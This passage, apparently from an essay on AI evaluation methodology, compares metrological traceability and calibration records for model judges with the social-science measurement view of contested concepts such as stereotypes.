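Checking that a model judge agrees with human raters 85% of the time is closer to what metrologists call verification, a check that an instrument performs acceptably. Ehrlich (2015), in *Traceability Considerations for the Characterization and Use of Measuring Systems*, warns that some verifications give results without an explicit uncertainty, which puts the traceability of those results in question.

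For every link in a chain, Possolo and colleagues ask for a defined property, a full description of the measuring system, a result with its uncertainty, a full specification of the reference, and a way of monitoring both the system and the reference. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds raw signals, the steps that transformed them, and known interferences. For a language model that measures text, a usable record would contain:

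- the definition of the property, the unit being counted (answers, sentences or conversations), and the rule for borderline cases;
- the model and version, the exact prompt, the settings, the rule that turns output into a number, and what happened to refusals;
- who the raters were, their instructions, every individual label, and whether they saw a model's verdict first;
- how the team drew the calibration sample, and the counts of each combination of human label and model label, separately for each system or group it compares;
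- known influence quantities, such as length and order, with the size of their effects;
- the date of the calibration, the results of later checks, and the raw outputs.

With such a record, the corrected score from the running example could be reported as "In March, 60% of these answers (95% interval 51% to 69%) were ones that most of our three trained raters would call correct under version 2 of the guide." The interval covers only the sampling uncertainty in the judge's scores and the calibration. Readers could see from the individual labels how often the raters disagreed, and anyone who distrusts the guide could relabel the same answers with a different one.

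### Metrology or social science

Some researchers want to apply metrology to AI evaluation much more widely. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats trust in medical AI as a metrological problem, to which the ideas of measurand, uncertainty and traceability apply directly. It argues that AI should be calibrated before it enters clinical practice, as other instruments must be. This is convincing for tasks such as detecting an irregular heartbeat from a wearable device's pulse signal, one of Bilson and colleagues' case studies, because doctors have a reasonably clear definition of the condition and other ways to confirm it.

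*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates four levels in measuring concepts that people define differently: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments, and the measurements. To measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups, for example, researchers would choose the groups and list the patterns that count, such as comparing people to animals, before writing instructions for annotators or building a classifier. Members of those groups could challenge the list without knowing any machine learning, for instance by pointing out that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

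Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. For example, two well-known benchmarks for stereotypes gave crowdworkers only a general definition, so the workers had to decide whether a true generalization counts as a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues also argue that checking against labelled data is not enough, because it tests only one narrow kind of validity. They would add tests like those in the Construct Validity Protocol for embeddings, and would also ask whether experts find the definition complete and what harm the measurement might do.

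The two positions are more compatible than they may seem, since metrology also starts by defining the measurand. At NIST, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues combine them in *Branching Out* (2025). They break a broad measurand into a tree of narrower concepts and refer readers to Wallach and colleagues' work for validating those concepts. But they acknowledge that the method lacks advanced ways to capture uncertainty, so for now it is better for describing AI models than for comparing them.

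The real difference is what to do when people disagree on a definition. Metrology works best when everyone accepts one reference. Wallach and colleagues expect some concepts to remain contested, and they want researchers to re-examine an instrument's validity in each new context. That seems right for helpfulness and stereotypes, where groups with different definitions have different measurands and may need separate calibrations. A judge with a J of 0.9 against the crowdworkers' labels would accurately reproduce their mixture of definitions, but nobody could tell which definition of a stereotype its score referred to.
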